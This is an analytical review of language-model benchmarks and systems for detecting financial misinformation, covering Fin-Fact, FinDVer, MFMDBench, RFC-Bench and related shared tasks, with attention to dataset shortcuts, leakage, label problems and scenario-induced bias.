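On Financial Truth Guard, FMDLlama had an accuracy of 99.5 percent and RoBERTa 99.6 percent. RoBERTa has a few hundred million weights at most, and it can't look anything up. ChatGPT, which has far more knowledge of companies and markets, reached only 68 percent without fine-tuning. A small model can therefore learn to separate the real articles from the fake ones in this dataset from 2,900 examples, and general knowledge is not much of a substitute for that training. What the model learns could be a real difference in how people write false financial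 news, or an accident of how the dataset was assembled.

Knowing how the articles were collected would help to settle this, but Liu and colleagues do not say where they came from, who labelled them, or whether the real and fake ones had the same publishers. They call the dataset "simple" but do not investigate why.

A better-documented collection illustrates what can go wrong. The ISOT corpus of general news contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Detectors routinely score above 98 percent on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for the reason and found several:

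- The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones.
- The real and fake articles have entirely different subject tags, so a classifier that reads only the tag gets every article right.
- In an ordinary random split, 19 percent of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

Removing all three problems lowered the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the thousand most informative words. The two groups of publishers write so differently that a classifier can tell them apart from almost any sample of their vocabulary. The same kind of classifier ranked true and false statements little better than chance when tested on *LIAR*, a separate collection of short political claims. Some loss was inevitable because short claims are very different from news articles,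 but none of Verma's models beat a program that always chose the more common label.

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, but the more capable model didn't help. It reached an F1 of 0.9993 on ordinary test articles, but when the test covered different topics from the training set, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simple classifier. Its validation score had been 0.9995, so choosing a checkpoint on validation data doesn't protect against a shortcut that those data also contain.

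The detector may learn more than the publisher's style, however. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, includes a test of a detector trained on ISOT. It correctly classified 73 of 100 true Reuters stories from outside the corpus and 67 of 100 from the *New York Times*, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the detector had relied only on Reuters' style, it should have done much better on the Reuters stories, so it had probably also learned something about the topics or period covered by its training data.

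None of this proves that Financial Truth Guard has the same flaw. Verma recommends some easy checks that would help to find out: training a classifier on the metadata alone, training one on a few hundred articles, and testing on topics absent from the training set. Testing on new publishers would be even more informative. Without such checks, FMDLlama's 99.5 percent accuracy shows that it can sort this collection, but is weak evidence that it would recognise false financial news from elsewhere.

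Better training data are scarce because little labelled fake news about finance is openly available. To work around this, *FinFakeBERT* (Fazlija, Bakiji and Dauti, 2025) fine-tuned BERT in stages, first on accurate financial articles and a large collection of fake news from many fields, then on a small set of fake financial stories.

### MFMDQwen and its nine test sets

FMDLlama learned only from English texts. In April 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Chinese, Greek and Bengali, as well as English, in *MFMDQwen*. They trained all the weights of Qwen3 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 4,837 examples for two epochs, with a learning rate ten times FMDLlama's. The paper also mentions a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, but gives settings only for ordinary fine-tuning. It refers to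 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights but describes training only the 8B model. The two larger models are used untuned for comparison, along with models of 70 and 72 billion weights.

The training data are much less evenly multilingual than the list of languages implies. About 42 percent of the examples are Chinese, while Greek has 115 and Bengali 195. The accompanying benchmark, MFMDBench, has nine parts:

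| Test set | Items | MFMDQwen, macro-F1 | Untuned Qwen3 8B | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global claims, Greek | 29 | 0.758 | 0.710 | 0.879 |
| Global claims, Bengali | 29 | 0.803 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| Global claims, Chinese | 29 | 0.710 | 0.431 | 0.710 |
| Global claims, English | 29 | 0.756 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| CHEF (Chinese claims with evidence) | 238 | 0.843 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| MDFEND (Chinese social media posts) | 265 | 0.913 | 0.604 | 0.819 |
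| BanMANI (Bengali posts with the original news) | 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| FinDVer (English claims with company reports) | 140 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.857 |
| RFC (altered English market news) | 1,652 | 0.954 | unclear | unclear |

Liu and colleagues count this as the best result on six of the nine, though two of those six, the Chinese and English global claims, are ties. The four global sets also seem to contain the same 29 claims in translation, since the model made the same mistake about Amazon in all four languages. Of the 144 claims these sets come from, 121 are false, so always answering "false" would be right about 84 percent of the time. MFMDQwen's accuracy was 86 percent in two of the languages and 90 percent in the other two, which is one or two more correct answers per language than always answering "false" would give.

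The gains on the two larger Chinese sets are much more convincing, and they account for about half of the rise in the average score, from 0.630 for untuned Qwen3 8B to 0.818. On CHEF, no competing model exceeded 0.320, though all of them had the evidence in the prompt and one was nine times the size of MFMDQwen. Only MFMDQwen had examples, 894 of them, of how CHEF's annotators separated "refuted" from "not enough information", and this probably explains the gap better than the other models being bad at reading Chinese evidence.

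The RFC result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Eight of the ten competing models have the same scores for RFC as for MDFEND to three decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error because the two sets differ in size, language and task. The other two, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.543 and 0.466 on RFC, so MFMDQwen is probably far ahead. But RFC pairs real paragraphs with altered copies, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether they kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. If an original was in the training set and its altered copy in the test set, the model could have classified the copy by how it differed from the original.

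MFMDQwen lost on three datasets. On BanMANI it lost by one item out of 21, and on the Greek claims it trailed Llama 3.3 70B, also on a tiny sample. The loss on FinDVer was more serious because fine-tuning made the model worse, even though 554 of its training examples came from that dataset. FinDVer tests whether a model can tell if a company's report supports a claim, which often requires arithmetic. In one case, the model accepted a claim that a working capital deficit had grown by 38.33 percent, when the report showed it growing from $84,255 to $116,603, an increase of 38.39 percent. In another, it accepted a claim that gave one share of a healthcare company's revenue correctly but put a second at 27 percent, when the report said 17.

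Liu and colleagues trained the model to produce final answers. This may have taught it to judge whether a claim looked consistent with a report without working through the numbers. Untuned Qwen3 8B reached 0.806 on FinDVer when it reasoned before answering and 0.750 when it didn't.

The benchmark also tests FMDLlama on unfamiliar data. Its average macro-F1 was 0.293, compared with 0.368 for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the four languages were new to FMDLlama, but it also did worse on FinDVer, which is in English, with an accuracy of 61 percent against 72 percent. If this was the version built from Llama 3.1, training on two datasets made the model worse at a closely related task.

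However, both macro-F1 figures are probably too low. Llama 3.1 8B got 72 percent of the FinDVer claims right, but its macro-F1 on them is 0.484. With two labels of about equal size, that is possible only if the average includes a third class with an F1 of zero, presumably for unusable answers. Averaging over only the two real labels gives 0.726, which is higher than MFMDQwen's 0.673.

### What fine-tuning can teach, and what it can't

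Fine-tuning most reliably improves the format of a model's answers. A model that refuses to answer, rambles or invents its own label scores badly however well it understands the content, and training on a few thousand examples largely fixes this. That helps an operator who needs a label for every item, but a clearer prompt or a newer model may achieve much of the same improvement without training.

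Fine-tuning can also teach a model the conventions annotators followed when applying a label. Labels such as "misleading" and "not enough information" have no fixed boundary, and a prompt rarely describes where a particular group of annotators drew it, but examples can show this. Learning one group's conventions hurts the detector when it is used on data that other people labelled by different rules.

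The texts themselves also contain recurring patterns. Some are what a detector should learn, such as the promises that scammers repeat, and others are accidental, such as the word "Reuters". The loss formula rewards the use of both kinds, as long as they make the right label more probable in the training set.

Gains from fine-tuning vary widely between models. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of fine-tuning in financial NLP* (2026), D’Amico, Maurino and colleagues had models sort 2,123 Reddit posts by whether the writer was buying a share, selling it or doing neither. Like misinformation detection, this task involves classifying short, untidy financial texts. Across 20 fine-tuned models, F1 improved by an average of 15.1 percent, and the best, a Mistral 7B, reached 86 percent. Some models gained nothing or got worse. Fine-tuning reduced the worst errors, such as mistaking "buy" for "sell",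 but sarcasm and indirect language remained difficult. Two older kinds of classifier beat every untuned language model and several of the fine-tuned ones, so a small model is worth trying first.

Fine-tuning cannot supply facts that emerge after training ends. If a company reports its quarterly revenue on Thursday, a detector trained on Wednesday has no record of the figure, and more old examples would not help it check Friday's headline. Even older facts may be unavailable to the model. MFMDQwen was given the claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The claim is true and years old, but it sounds unlikely, and with no evidence in the prompt, the model answered "false" in every language.

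Someone therefore has to put the missing fact in the prompt or build a system that finds it. *FinVet* (Araya and Liao, 2025) searches a store of financial claims and evidence, and also queries an outside fact-checking service for an existing verdict on the claim. If there is one, FinVet adopts it outright. FinVet reached an F1 of 0.85 on Fin-Fact, but the service may sometimes have returned the same verdict that the test label came from. When neither the service nor the search finds anything relevant, FinVet prompts a language model to consider the claim from the viewpoints of several experts and marks the source of its answer as "Parametric Knowledge", meaning what the model retained from training.

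## How well do models judge financial claims when they are given evidence?

A model given evidence along with a claim doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. In some tests the evidence comes from professional fact-checkers, and in others from the company's own filings. Models have reached about 85 percent accuracy on both. The results on company filings are better evidence that models can judge claims, because the fact-checkers' text often contains the verdict.

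### What Fin-Fact contains

Each entry in Fin-Fact combines a claim with parts of the article in which PolitiFact, Snopes or FactCheck reviewed it. Besides the claim's author, date and topic, Rangapur and colleagues recorded several pieces of text:

- a short summary (the "sci-digest" field)
- a longer passage of background (the "justification")
- the "evidence", which researchers use as the reference when they score a model's explanation

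The label "not enough information", which applies to 19 percent of the claims, apparently also covers mixed verdicts. One claim with this label is that a meme called "Beto O'Rourke's Reality Check" is a thorough evaluation of the facts by O'Rourke, a Texas politician. The fact-checkers had plenty of information about the meme and checked its five sections one by one.

Some entries in Fin-Fact have little to do with finance. Liu and colleagues illustrated FMDLlama's training with one of them, the question "Was a Florida Man Arrested After Throwing a Christmas Tree at His Wife?", which is labeled "true". *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such entries are. Two annotators with a background in finance screened 1,788 claims, made up of the Snopes claims from Fin-Fact and newer ones found with financial keywords. Only 502, or 28 percent, counted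 as financial, even though the definition was broad enough to include a claim about Monica Lewinsky's net worth. The share is probably higher among the PolitiFact claims, many of which concern taxes and public budgets. Still, a score on Fin-Fact largely measures general fact-checking.

The claims are hard to judge without evidence. When Rangapur and colleagues simply asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether each claim was true, it was right 50 percent of the time. Always answering "false" would have scored 43 percent.

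### The COLING 2025 challenge

In January 2025, a workshop at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics, hosted a competition based on Fin-Fact. The organisers, Liu and colleagues, provided 1,952 claims for training and kept 1,304 for testing. Teams could see their scores on a random 40 percent of the test claims during the competition. The organisers based the final ranking on the other 60 percent, about 782 claims, using the average of micro-F1 for the labels and ROUGE-1 for the explanations. Eight of the 32 registered teams published papers on their systems.

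| Rank | Team | Approach | Micro-F1 | ROUGE-1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dunamu ML | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with added claims | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| 2 | GGbond | Llama 3.2 11B Vision, fine-tuned with image descriptions | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | several open models, fine-tuned in two stages | 0.828 | 0.725 | 0.777 |
| 4 | Drocks | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.765 |
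| 5 | GMU-MU | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.579 | 0.668 |
| 6 | Ask Asper | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, with a second model as checker | 0.782 | 0.511 | 0.647 |
| 7 | Team FMD LLM | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.645 | 0.518 | 0.581 |
| 8 | Capybara | web search and prompting | 0.722 | 0.303 | 0.513 |
| – | FMDLlama (baseline) | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.584 |
| – | GPT-3.5 Turbo (baseline) | prompting | 0.701 | 0.261 | 0.481 |

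Dunamu ML labelled about 100 more claims correctly than FMDLlama and 70 more than GMU-MU, although all three started from the same 8-billion-weight model. The team had added claims from MOCHEG, a general fact-checking dataset, and had GPT-4 write the missing evidence for them. It also searched the added claims for similar ones and built worked examples from them. The result suggests that more training data helps, but some of the test claims may have been among the added ones, because MOCHEG's claims come from PolitiFact and Snopes, two of Fin-Fact's own sources. The organisers mention no check for duplicates in their account of the method.

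The team 1-800-SHARED-TASKS came second on labels alone, 14 correct answers behind Dunamu ML, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Purbey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe its system in *1-800-SHARED-TASKS at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*. The team fine-tuned five open models on the labels only, then trained the best of them on labels and explanations together. Starting with labels makes sense because the label has little influence on the loss in joint training.

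Images made no obvious difference to the labels. In *FMD-Mllama at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), competing as GGbond, had their model pick the most relevant image for each claim and describe it in words. Drocks, a team from Deloitte, ignored the images because many links were broken and many pictures were irrelevant, yet it got only about six fewer claims right than GGbond. Some images also reveal the correct label, such as one of a text message about an Amazon raffle with the word "SCAM" stamped across it. GPT-4V cited that warning in its explanation.

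In *Ask Asper at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Singh, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had a second model review and revise the first one's verdicts. Drocks fine-tuned the same base model without a reviewer and did slightly better, so there is no sign that the second model helped.

Drocks also published scores from before and after fine-tuning, which help explain the ranking. In *Deloitte (Drocks) at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, Abburi, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used only 918 training claims, 306 for each label. On 196 validation claims, fine-tuning raised micro-F1 from 0.665 to 0.776, or 22 more correct answers, and ROUGE-1 from 0.319 to 0.726. Nearly four-fifths of the gain in the overall score therefore came from explanations that matched the fact-checkers' wording more closely.

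Capybara came last because of its explanations. On labels, its combination of web search and prompting did about as well as FMDLlama and got about 16 more claims right than GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may overstate how well the method works, since a search for a well-known old rumour can easily return the Snopes article about it. But Capybara had to find its own evidence, while the fine-tuned entries mostly relied on passages the organisers supplied.

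### Does the input give the answer away?

Kawamura (2025), in *Team FMD LLM at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, found a shortcut for judging claims without reading them. The summary field was empty for 364 of the training claims, and 339 of those were true. Labelling a claim true if its summary was missing and false otherwise gave the right answer for 62 percent of the training claims. Fine-tuned BERT had about the same accuracy on the test set.

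Where a summary exists, it may reveal even more, as in the entry about Biden and shareholder capitalism. Drocks and FMDLlama both included the summaries in their prompts.

The background passage is equally problematic because it comes from the fact-checkers' own article. The passage for the Christmas tree claim opens with "In early January 2023, we received", and the explanation that FMDLlama had to learn states that "this was a real headline". The article about a claim that Obamacare was bankrupting Medicare states that the claim "flies in the face of evidence". A model given this text only has to find the verdict in it. A fairer test would supply what the fact-checkers started with, such as the speech, the budget table or the original news report.

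The explanation scores support this suspicion. Rangapur and colleagues gave the background passages to BART-Large, an older model often used for summarising, and compared its output with the evidence field. The output scored 0.81 on ROUGE-1, the same as Dunamu ML's winning score. The two scores may not cover the same claims, but it seems a system could do very well on explanations just by shortening its input.

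Kawamura then tested whether Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, would use the absence of a summary as a cue, fine-tuning it on four versions of the prompt. Two versions included a line stating whether the summary was empty ("True" or "False"), and two did not. None included the summary itself. The model wrote its label before the explanation in one version of each pair and after it in the other.

| Order of output | Micro-F1 without the line | Micro-F1 with the line |
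|---|---|---|
| Label first | 0.736 | 0.697 |
| Explanation first | 0.606 | 0.497 |

These scores come from the public part of the test set, which was easier. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.763 on it and 0.701 on the part used for the final ranking.

The extra line made the results worse, though with the label first the drop is small enough to be chance. With the explanation first, the model scored 0.497, when it could probably have scored about 0.62 by copying the "True" or "False" from the extra line. This model did not learn that shortcut, but a larger one might well do so. The test also does not show how much the text of the summaries helps, which matters more for judging the leading teams' scores.

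Writing the explanation before the label lowered the score by 13 points without the extra line and by 20 with it, differences too large to be chance on about 520 claims. Kawamura suggests that a choice between three fixed labels is easier to learn when it comes first. Another probable reason is that such a small model writes poor explanations, and a label written after an explanation depends on it.

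### Checking claims against company filings

*FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) avoided the leak by using companies' own reports as the evidence. Financial professionals wrote 2,400 claims about 523 quarterly and annual reports. They first wrote claims that a report supports, then changed some so that the report contradicts them. Some claims can be checked just by finding facts in the text and tables, while others require a calculation or outside knowledge of finance.

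GPT-4o was the most accurate of the 16 models tested, at 76.2 percent. Two chartered financial analysts averaged 93.3 percent, and two computer science undergraduates averaged 86.7 percent. The human figures are rough because they are based on only 60 claims.

GPT-4o was also working with incomplete evidence. A search step had picked the ten passages from each report that seemed most relevant, and on the 700 claims set aside for development these contained only about half of the evidence that the annotators had marked. Zhao and colleagues varied the input on those 700 claims:

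| What GPT-4o received | Label only | Reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages from a search | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| The whole report | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| Exactly the marked evidence | – | 83.0% |

Missing evidence therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and the professionals. The other 10 remain even when the model is given the right passages. Zhao and colleagues examined 75 of its mistakes and found figures taken from the wrong place in a table, faulty calculations and gaps in financial knowledge.

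Unlike the input in Fin-Fact, the wording of the claims contains few clues about whether they are true. With a search method that found only 12 percent of the evidence, four models scored between 58 and 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Reasoning before giving a label helped GPT-4o but hurt Kawamura's small model. The tasks were quite different, since GPT-4o worked through a problem in its own way, often with arithmetic, while Kawamura's model imitated the prose of fact-checkers. The benefit may also be shrinking. On a sample of 500 FinDVer claims, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen3 models with and without this reasoning step.

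In that sample, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini both had an accuracy of 83.0 percent, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B had 82.0 percent. Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 84.8 percent. It is odd that models of such different sizes scored so similarly. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, since FinDVer's annotators initially agreed on only 90.3 percent of them. Stronger models have come out since, so the current best score could be higher.

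Having experts write claims is expensive, so Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate them in *FISCAL*. Qwen3 32B extracted numerical claims from passages in company filings. Other steps reworded a claim, or altered the passage so it no longer supported the claim, for example by changing a value, moving a figure to the wrong year or deleting the relevant fact. Two more models checked the results, and only items on which both agreed were kept. This produced 14,304 training items and 1,784 test items.

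Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model, on the data using LoRA. The model outputs "yes" if the document supports the claim and "no" otherwise.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own | 67.3 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| FinDVer | 59.7 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 58.4 |
| Fin-Fact | 53.1 | 60.7 | 87.2 | 47.4 |

Fine-tuning helped on all three datasets, so some of what the model learned carries over to claims written by people. But the gain on FinDVer was a little over half the gain on FISCAL's own data, and the gain on Fin-Fact was smaller still. Precision and recall here refer to supported claims, so low recall means the model rejected many true claims. The published FinDVer figures imply that it rejected 42 percent of the supported claims and 93 percent of the contradicted ones. If it were used to flag false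 claims, 31 percent of the claims it flagged would be true, even if half of all the claims it checked were false.

The training data may explain this. A "no" in FISCAL can mean either that the document contradicts the claim or that it lacks the relevant fact. On FinDVer, the model received passages from a search, and if the search missed the evidence, the model answered as it had been trained to by saying "no". A lower threshold for "yes" might recover some of the claims it wrongly rejected. Separate labels for "contradicted" and "not found" would be more useful to a reviewer, who needs to know whether to challenge the claim or keep looking for evidence.

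False alarms were far more common when newer models checked whole financial statements for consistency. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the statements of 43 large US companies, altered single numbers in copies of them, and gave the models a checklist of relationships to verify. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100 percent of the unaltered statements. The test statements left out some line items, so the figures shown didn't always add up to the totals. A checklist probably encourages a model to treat every such gap as an error. In one run, the model caught every alteration and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 79 percent of alterations once Panda rounded the figures as real reports do. Its actual false alarm rate could also be as high as about 7 percent, since the test included only 43 unaltered statements.

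A more cautious design accepts a claim only after matching it to tagged data. *VeriFin* (2026) checks numerical answers that language models write about company filings. It looks up the figures in XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their accounts, and works out the required formula independently of the answer. In tests on three datasets, including 600 new questions, all accepted answers whose correctness was known were right. The system could still turn away many correct answers, so an operator would also need to know how many it leaves for a person to check.

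### Does a described role or background change the verdict?

A detector's prompt may contain more than a claim and its evidence, such as a description of the person a chatbot is helping. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called MFMD-Scen to test whether such details affect verdicts. They asked 22 models to judge 144 claims as true or false, with no evidence, then repeated the test with a short scenario in the prompt.

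The scenarios put the model in the position of a retail investor, a finance professional or a company owner. Some added a habit such as following the crowd, others a region, and others an ethnicity and religion. The prompt also told the model to take the scenario into account, so some of the changes may come from following that instruction, even though whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who is reading it.

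Liu and colleagues measured the effect as a change in F1, separately for true and false claims:

bias = |F1 with the scenario − F1 without it|

F1 can miss changes in individual verdicts. If a scenario makes a model get one true claim wrong but corrects its verdict on another, the changes cancel out and F1 stays the same.

Results on the false claims were fairly stable. In English, the personality scenarios changed the models' F1 by only about 0.02 to 0.03 on average. Results on the true claims varied more. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.68 on them without a scenario, 0.72 when given the role of an investor or business owner in the Asia-Pacific region, and 0.57 when the scenario was set in mainland China. DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning fell from 0.36 to 0 in the mainland China scenarios, meaning it recognised none of the true claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, improved in all five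 regions for which Liu and colleagues compared models with human volunteers.

On average, scenarios involving retail investors, crowd-following or Asian markets made models worse at recognising true claims, while American settings made them better. Models tended to score lower when the retail investor was Chinese and higher when the investor was American. With several other groups, including Arab Muslims, models scored lower when the retail investor belonged to the group but higher when the company owner did.

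Only 23 of the 144 claims are true, so one changed verdict can move the F1 for true claims by about 3 points. The smaller differences between ethnic and religious groups are therefore weak evidence of a consistent bias, though a drop as large as DeepSeek's can't be dismissed. Good evidence in the prompt might make the verdicts steadier, but MFMD-Scen doesn't test this. An operator can avoid most of the risk by leaving any description of the user out of the prompt that produces the label.

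## Can a model tell that a news paragraph was altered without seeing the original?

A reader who sees a market headline just after it appears has no filing or fact-check to compare it with. In tests that imitate this situation using RFC-Bench, Jiang and colleagues' collection of altered market news, general models did about as well as chance, while models fine-tuned on the collection reached 96 percent accuracy. That is higher than the text alone should allow, so the fine-tuned models probably learned something about how the researchers made or divided the collection.

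### How GPT-4.1 rewrote the news

Jiang and colleagues started with 1,404 Yahoo Finance articles, each consisting of a title and a summary. The articles cover 223 shares and appeared between 25 April and 15 December 2025. Keyword rules sorted them by the type of alteration that would suit them, and GPT-4.1 classified the rest. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the articles, using a separate prompt for each type. After checks, 1,826 pairs of an original and an altered copy remained. That is more than the number of articles, so GPT-4.1 must have rewritten some of them more than once.

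| Alteration | Pairs | What should stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 532 | companies, dates and, where possible, numbers | Nvidia's shares "jumped 6.5%" becomes "dropped 6.5%" |
| Number | 703 | events, and whether a figure rose or fell | Hilton's shares "Up 11.2%" becomes "Up 0.6%" |
| Sentiment | 253 | every fact and figure | experts who find a share attractive now urge investors to go "all-in" |
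| Cause | 338 | the outcome | raw material costs replace tariffs as the reason for lower profits |

A program rejected rewrites that were much longer or shorter than the original. For sentiment, it also used FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, to check that good news hadn't become bad. A financial analyst then reviewed every rewrite and corrected or removed the faulty ones. A second expert spot-checked 238 of them and approved 220. Finally, two annotators judged the rewrites, and the experts settled disputes. This process kept 1,826 of the 2,042 candidates.

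These checks are good evidence that GPT-4.1 mostly followed its instructions, but weaker evidence that the altered paragraphs resemble what a journalist would write. Some clearly don't. In the one about Nvidia, the stock is "down more than 1,200% over three years", but a stock can't lose more than 100% of its value.

The benchmark labels sentiment rewrites false even though their facts are supposed to be true. One altered paragraph reports that McDonald's sales "decisively surpassed estimates". A model accepted it as true, which Jiang and colleagues count as a mistake and attribute to the paragraph's convincing news style and fabricated figures. But the wording looks like a sentiment rewrite, and the rules for those forbid changing figures. If it is one, the model judged the facts correctly and missed only the exaggerated tone.

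### One paragraph or two

Jiang and colleagues gave 14 untuned models one paragraph at a time and asked whether it was true or false. Accuracy ranged from 45.2 to 53.6 percent. FMDLlama, which had been fine-tuned on other financial data, scored 51.8 percent. In a second task, the models received both the original and the altered copy and had to name the type of alteration.

| Model | One paragraph, no examples | One paragraph, two examples | Both versions, naming the alteration |
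|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 53.6% | – | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8% | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7% | 58.4% | 96.9% |
| FMDLlama | 51.8% | – | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 49.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | – | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 56.5% | 97.7% |

These figures leave out invalid answers, which were common for some of the open models. The last column also can't be compared directly with the others, because that task has four possible answers and always choosing "number" would score 39 percent. Still, hardly any models could tell from a single paragraph that it had been altered, though most could describe an alteration very well when they had both versions.

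Some of the examples in Jiang and colleagues' paper show models doubting too much. One model rejected a genuine paragraph about Tesla because a forecast of falling earnings had no authoritative source. Another correctly rejected an altered report on the carmaker NIO, but only because it believed the year was 2023 and the events hadn't happened yet. By that reasoning it would have rejected the original too. The paper nevertheless concludes that models are "accommodation-first", meaning that they accept plausible text unless something prompts them to doubt it, which may be true of some models.

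The two GPT-5 models scored about 45 and 46 percent, which is too far below half to be chance in a test of more than 3,600 paragraphs. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it gave the same answer to about five paragraphs in six and was wrong more often than right on the rest. Reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy to 54.3 percent. The paragraphs therefore contain a weak signal, which these models associate with the wrong label. Perhaps they treat prose by GPT-4.1, a related OpenAI model, as more normal than a journalist's, though nobody has tested this. Giving GPT-5 Mini two worked examples raised its accuracy from 45.2 to 56.5 percent.

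Jiang and colleagues tested whether the task is possible by giving 80 items to two people. A financial professional with two years' experience got about 57 right, and a student of financial engineering got 46.

| | Direction | Number | Sentiment | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 90% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Student | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Each cell covers only 20 items, so most of the differences mean little. The student's total is compatible with guessing, but the professional's isn't, and Jiang and colleagues take the professional's result as proof that the task is solvable and the models are at fault. That seems too strong, because they don't report how many of the 80 items were unaltered, and if most were altered, a generally suspicious person would do well. The professional's description also fits one of the experts who had audited the rewrites. If it was the same person,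 familiarity with how GPT-4.1 rewrites text could have helped. On altered numbers, both people got exactly half right.

### The 2026 shared task

In early 2026, some of the same researchers turned RFC-Bench into a competition for a workshop at ICWSM, a conference on social media. The rules required systems to label a paragraph true or false from its text alone (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *icwsm 2026 fmd*). Teams received the training data on 5 March and the unlabelled test data on 22 March, and then had two days to submit answers.

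| System | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Fact4ac | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Alsper | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Coherence | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| DeepTruth | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| mfPE | 60.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with two examples (baseline) | 55.2% | 57.0% |

Hoang and Nguyen, who competed as Fact4ac, used LoRA to fine-tune six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Before the official test, they randomly split the released data into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing. On this development test, the models scored between 49 and 56 percent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, and with no examples in the prompt, all six scored between 94 and 96 percent.

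The smallest model scored 96 percent, the same as the largest, which has 64 times as many weights. This suggests that the task doesn't require judgment about markets, since the larger model should have some advantage there. Adding the same two examples to every prompt raised the largest model's score to 97 percent but lowered the smallest's to 86 percent, probably because the longer prompt made a simple pattern harder for the smallest model to learn.

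The leading systems scored close together, with only eight correct answers in a thousand separating first place from third on the private test. Liu and colleagues reached 95.4 percent with MFMDQwen, a different model that they trained simultaneously on eight other datasets. They probably used the competition's own split, because the leaderboard percentages fit tests of 652 and 1,000 paragraphs, which add up to the 1,652 in their test set. So several groups found an easily learned signal that gives about 96 percent accuracy, but GPT-4.1 could hardly detect it.

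Part of the gain must come from learning what the label means. Hoang and Nguyen asked the model whether the information is "true or false", not whether somebody had rewritten it, so an untuned model has no basis for labelling a factually correct but overexcited paragraph false. This can't explain the results on altered numbers, though, where "false" has its ordinary meaning.

### What the text can reveal

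Hoang and Nguyen illustrate the difficulty with a headline about the hotel company Hilton. The original reads "Hilton Worldwide (HLT) Up 11.2% Since Last Earnings Report: Can It Continue?" In the altered copy, the rise is 0.6 percent and every other word is the same, including those in the three sentences that follow. Because a 0.6 percent rise is common, a reader who doesn't know what Hilton's shares did has almost no evidence that the figure was changed.

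The limit has an exact form. Let P(*x* | original) be the probability that a randomly chosen original has the text *x*, and P(*x* | altered) the same for altered copies. If a test contains equal numbers of both, the best accuracy that any reader of the text can achieve is

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σₓ | P(*x* | original) − P(*x* | altered) |

If every text is equally likely to be an original or an altered copy, the best possible accuracy is 50 percent. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning can't improve on that, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell which it is. Only outside knowledge can help. A newer model might have been trained on the real article, and a person could look up Hilton's share price in a few seconds.

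The two versions are seldom exactly as likely as each other. "Can It Continue?" perhaps fits a rise of 11.2 percent slightly better than a rise of 0.6 percent. The rules for altering numbers also affect how often some figures appear. For most percentages, the new figure had to be less than half the old one or at least one and a half times as large, so very small and very large figures are probably more common among the altered copies. Suppose 10 percent of altered headlines about a rise give a figure below 1 percent, compared with 5 percent of genuine ones. A reader who answers "altered" whenever the rise is that small will be right two times in three.

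That is a real advantage, but it is far below 96 percent. A reader with no outside knowledge could be right that often only if originals and altered copies differed so much that hardly any text could plausibly be either. The Hilton pair doesn't differ that much, and neither do many of the pairs in which a cause was changed. In one case that the reviewers set aside, the altered copy attributed a rise in the Dow Jones index to "investor positioning and technical buying" instead of fresh economic data, and market reports offer both explanations every week.

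### Cues of deception

Hoang and Nguyen's explanation is that fine-tuning trained their models to detect subtle linguistic cues of manipulation, such as flawed causal reasoning or a tone that doesn't suit the facts. RFC-Bench contains such cues. One is the 1,200 percent loss in the Nvidia paragraph, and the professional's results on reversed directions suggest there are others.

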